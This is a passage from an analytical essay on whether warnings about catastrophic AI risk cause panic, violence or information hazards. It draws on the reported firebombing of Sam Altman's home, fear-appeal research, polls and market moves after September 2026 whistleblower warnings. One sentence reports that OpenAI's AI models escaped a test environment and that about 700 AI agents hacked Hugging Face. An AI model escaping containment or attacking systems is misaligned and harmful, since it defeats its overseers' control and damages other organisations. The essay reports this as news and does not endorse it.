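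They advise talking about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction. This mutes the extinction warning without hiding anything. People could still lose trust if they felt that campaigners had recruited them for one cause to serve another.

### Violence

The most serious objection to AI-risk warnings is that they might lead someone to kill. At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported no injuries. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters. Brooke Jenkins, the city's district attorney, called for less heated rhetoric about AI, according to KPRC's *FBI activity underway at Spring home reportedly tied to attack* (2026).

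According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the accused travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company. He was carrying a document entitled "Your Last Warning", which argued against AI, called for killing AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. Fortune reports that it also discussed the risk AI poses to humanity. According to Transformer, he had written blog posts about existential risk and reportedly sent 34 messages to the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

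The accused has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that in July 2026 his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time. Federal prosecutors said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. If the document is his, beliefs about AI influenced his choice of target. It is much less clear that he would have harmed nobody if he had never seen warnings about extinction. The journey and the list also suggest planning, which is very unlike a frightened crowd losing control.

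Other hostility towards Altman had no evident connection to fear of extinction. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people for shooting at his house, and they reportedly had no link to the first suspect. Strangers on Instagram and Reddit cheered the firebombing. Transformer connects their reaction to wider anger at unaccountable billionaires, which quieter warnings about extinction would not remove.

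Transformer also argues that decades of talk about the existential stakes of climate change have not produced the violence one would expect if such talk reliably radicalised people. It adds that political organising gives frightened and angry people something better to do. The comparison is useful but loose, because climate change has no small group of executives whom people can blame for building the danger, and its worst effects are further away than those some AI researchers predict. A single attack cannot show how often warnings lead to violence, but even a very rare killing counts heavily when weighing the harms of warnings against their benefits.

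Warnings about AI's dangers can be separated from calls to act on them. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction risk, parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. The Center could reject such talk without retracting its warning. Sherman said he regretted the language.

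Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who give perhaps the bluntest warnings, make the same distinction. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Are you saying we should panic?*, they write that officials should take the problem seriously but that they "don't see how panicking would help". They say people did not survive the Second World War or the Cold War by panicking, and that stopping superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) will take level heads and international cooperation. They reject violence partly because it would make that cooperation harder. Their answer shows that people can predict the end of humanity and ask for calm without contradicting themselves, though a reader who believes the book's title may still see an attack as the lesser evil.

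### Information that helps people build dangerous AI

A warning can also do harm by teaching or tempting people to build the thing it describes. True information that can cause harm when it spreads is called an information hazard. In this case the harm comes from calm, competent readers, so evidence about panic is not relevant to it.

Some AI safety researchers kept quiet for years because, according to Transformer, they thought public attention might set off a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to think so, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the risk to a wide audience, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. The argument for keeping quiet is weaker now that several companies are openly racing, because they would learn little from another general warning, but it still applies to technical details.

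A case from November 2026 shows how a company can withhold details and leave the warning public. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping the same details from its rivals.

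## Do findings about sudden disasters apply to a slow, abstract risk?

Most of the disaster evidence comes from emergencies that people could see and that lasted minutes, hours or days. Catastrophic AI risk is a slow risk: a danger that builds over months or years, that people know about mainly through experts, and that they cannot see directly. A building fire differs from it in several ways that affect how frightened people behave:

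| | Building fire | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes | Months or years, perhaps with a sudden end |
| Visibility | Smoke, heat and alarms | Forecasts, test results and a few incidents |
| Agreement that the danger is real | Nearly everyone agrees once they see smoke | Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is |
| Protective action (what a warned person can do to reduce the danger) | Leave the building | Mostly political, and useful only if many people join in |
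| Others in the same danger | Everyone in the building, often within sight | Everyone, but scattered and divided over whether the danger exists |

AI risk has become a little more visible. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had escaped from a test environment, and about 700 AI agents had then hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The analysts interviewed for ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) all accepted that AI could do substantial harm, but they still disagreed sharply about whether it could escape human control and kill millions of people.

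### Less flight, but perhaps less cooperation

Panic flight should be even rarer after a warning about AI than in a fire. It usually requires a confined space and closing escape routes, and a warning about AI involves neither, so nobody can save themselves by pushing past others to an exit.

People in a fire have reasons to cooperate that readers of an alarming article lack. They can see the same smoke as the person next to them, and that person may need help. If Drury and his co-authors are right that a shared threat turns strangers into a group, the effect should be weaker when half the strangers think there is no threat.

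A slow risk also leaves time for reactions that disaster researchers seldom study, such as bank runs, hoarding, moral panic, lasting anxiety and resignation. Bank runs are the clearest case, because they don't require anyone to lose self-control. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains why. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. If you expect other customers to withdraw their money, it is sensible to withdraw yours before the cash runs out. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

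In a bank run, as in a crowded room with a closing exit, people who wait may be too late, so evidence that people stay calm in earthquakes offers little reassurance. But deposit insurance removes most savers' reason to run, and a warning that AI may kill everyone doesn't imply that one bank is weaker than another.

### Experiments with frightening messages

Psychologists have tested many messages meant to change people's behaviour by frightening them, usually about their health. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples, with 27,372 participants, in *Appealing to Fear*. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, which is a modest effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

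Frightening messages worked better when they also told people they could do something effective about the danger, but messages without such advice still worked on average. Messages recommending a one-time action, such as a medical test, worked better than those recommending a lasting habit. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which frightening people backfired.

This is evidence against the idea that fear generally makes people useless, but it applies imperfectly to AI. Someone frightened of cancer can book a test, while someone frightened of AI can phone a politician but can't control what the politician does. Most of the experiments were also brief, so they can't show what years of frightening news would do.

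Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than sudden disasters are, and the results are less encouraging. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reported that alarming images caught people's attention but tended to make climate change feel distant and beyond their control. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages designed to provoke negative emotions increased the sharing of climate information the most, by about 12%. None of the approaches increased the effort people put into a tedious task that earned money for planting trees, and several reduced it. A frightening message about a slow risk may therefore spread widely without leading people to do much.

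Lasting anxiety is also common. Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change*. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The survey can't show how much of this distress came from warnings rather than from heatwaves, floods or anger at governments.

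More than half of the respondents also thought humanity was doomed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that, even so, support for European green parties had not surged. That could reflect resignation, but six of the ten countries surveyed were outside Europe and some respondents were too young to vote.

### An asteroid with published odds

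In early 2025, space agencies told the public that an asteroid might hit the Earth. Astronomers had discovered the asteroid, 2024 YR4, in December 2024. It was roughly 40 to 90 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. NASA's published odds of an impact on 22 December 2032 rose to 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to almost nothing within a week after new observations.

Such a rise and fall is normal. Each observation narrows the range of paths the asteroid might take. While the Earth is still within that range, it takes up a larger share as the range shrinks, so the odds of impact rise. The odds drop sharply once the range no longer includes the Earth.

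The figures made headlines around the world without any widely reported hoarding or flight. This shows that officials can publish a small, changing probability of disaster without causing havoc. But it was an easy test, because the date was almost eight years away, a miss was always far more likely than a hit, and everyone could expect better measurements to settle the question. No comparable measurements can settle it for AI, and nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's odds of impact from its orbit.

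### The warnings of September 2026

A harder test came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before his shares would have vested.

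Two days later the post had more than 150 million views. View counts don't measure how many people read a post or were convinced by it, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that a very similar 2024 resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike drew only 6.1 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

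On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. *Who owns the AI alarm?* (Specht, 2026) reports that Musk had dismissed Coxon's warning as a "psy op" only days before. On 14 September, President Trump told a technology conference that fears about AI were a "sick conspiracy". The public therefore heard the heads of the leading companies confirm the danger and the president deny it, whereas people who hear a fire alarm seldom get such conflicting messages.

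Coxon also gave ordinary people little to do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he proposed no law, named no project to shut down, and appealed mainly to other AI researchers. She thought his post was more likely to create anxiety than change. The experiments on frightening messages give her view some support, since such messages work better when they include advice. But politicians did respond, and other people online soon urged the public to call their legislators.

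### What people told pollsters

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported polls after the warnings. YouGov (2023) and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) give earlier figures.

| Poll | Date | Americans surveyed | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
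| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned they were, "if at all", that AI would end the human race | 46% concerned |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | The same | 43% concerned |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said likely |
| Reuters | 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | AI's current impact on society | 39% said negative |
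| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

The 46% and 73% figures for concern about extinction come from different questions, so they don't show that concern jumped. YouGov asked about the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, which is easier to agree with. Asking people how concerned they are may also put the idea of concern into their heads. The much lower figure of 27% came from a question about how likely extinction was.

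Polls that repeat a question are a better guide, and they show little change in September. The share of people who told Reuters that AI was having a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39%, which could be chance. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Opinion had moved much more before then, and the March figure was 11 points higher than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

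These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the warnings, because they include no group of similar Americans who hadn't heard them. In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for slower development. They had also been hearing about job losses, data centres and the Hugging Face attack.

A longer comparison suggests that concern about AI risk is becoming partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. One month of warnings can't explain a change over three years. But if the division lasts, Americans are unlikely to respond to AI risk as a single threatened group.

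CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% favoured slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Futurism reported a Politico poll from the same month under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), but the poll was about whether AI could destroy humanity, and people can believe that without being terrified.

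This alarm would count as a moral panic only if it were out of proportion to the evidence, and no poll can establish that. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post may have set off an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. He notes that this can happen with true claims as well as false ones.

### Markets and behaviour

The predicted stock market collapse did not happen. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's call, an index of American chipmakers fell by more than 5% and Nvidia closed down 3.3%, but the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost only about 0.5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Both indexes had fallen further on 23 June, when investors were worried about debt-funded AI spending and interest rates. The chip index lost 7.9% that day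 and the Nasdaq 2.2%, according to Business Today's *Wall Street Slides As AI Spending Fears Hammer Chip Stocks* (2026).

Investors also sold selectively. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning while the chipmakers fell. One analyst's explanation was that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell data-centre equipment but save money for those that buy it. That is a judgement about profits, and investors who expected the world to end would have had little reason to buy Alphabet. Oil prices and bond yields were also rising, so the fall in chip shares was not entirely a reaction to the warnings.

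There is much less evidence about what ordinary people did. News coverage of those weeks describes worry and political argument but no bank runs or waves of hoarding. Journalists would probably have noticed queues outside banks, so the lack of such reports is some evidence that there were none. It is very weak evidence about insomnia, depression or students giving up on their courses, which few people would report to a newspaper and which researchers may take years to measure. The attack on Altman's home came five months before these warnings, so it was not a response to them.

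People's answers to pollsters are a poor substitute, because belief and behaviour can differ widely. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not name it. They may have felt helpless, or they may not have believed their own answer very firmly. People also use AI despite worrying about it. In August, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

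### Calls for calmer language

On 21 September, several members of a United Nations scientific panel on AI criticised "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI risks. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. She wanted scientists to work out what they do and don't know. The members were speaking for themselves, and they did not say the danger was imaginary.

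Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, warned in July that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. At the September event, according to Chen Xin (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, he asked people to distinguish what scientists know about AI risk from what they can only infer, on which experts disagree. A speaker could follow this request for more accurate warnings and still say that extinction is possible.

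Nathan Gardels makes a different claim in Noema, the magazine he edits. He says that conceding the danger raises anxiety. This is plausible, because a warning is more frightening when it comes from the people who build the technology. The September polls don't settle whether he is right, because they found little change in general attitudes to AI but did not compare anxiety before and after the warnings. Playing down a danger can also keep people anxious, as the Japanese government's reassurances about radiation from Fukushima probably did.
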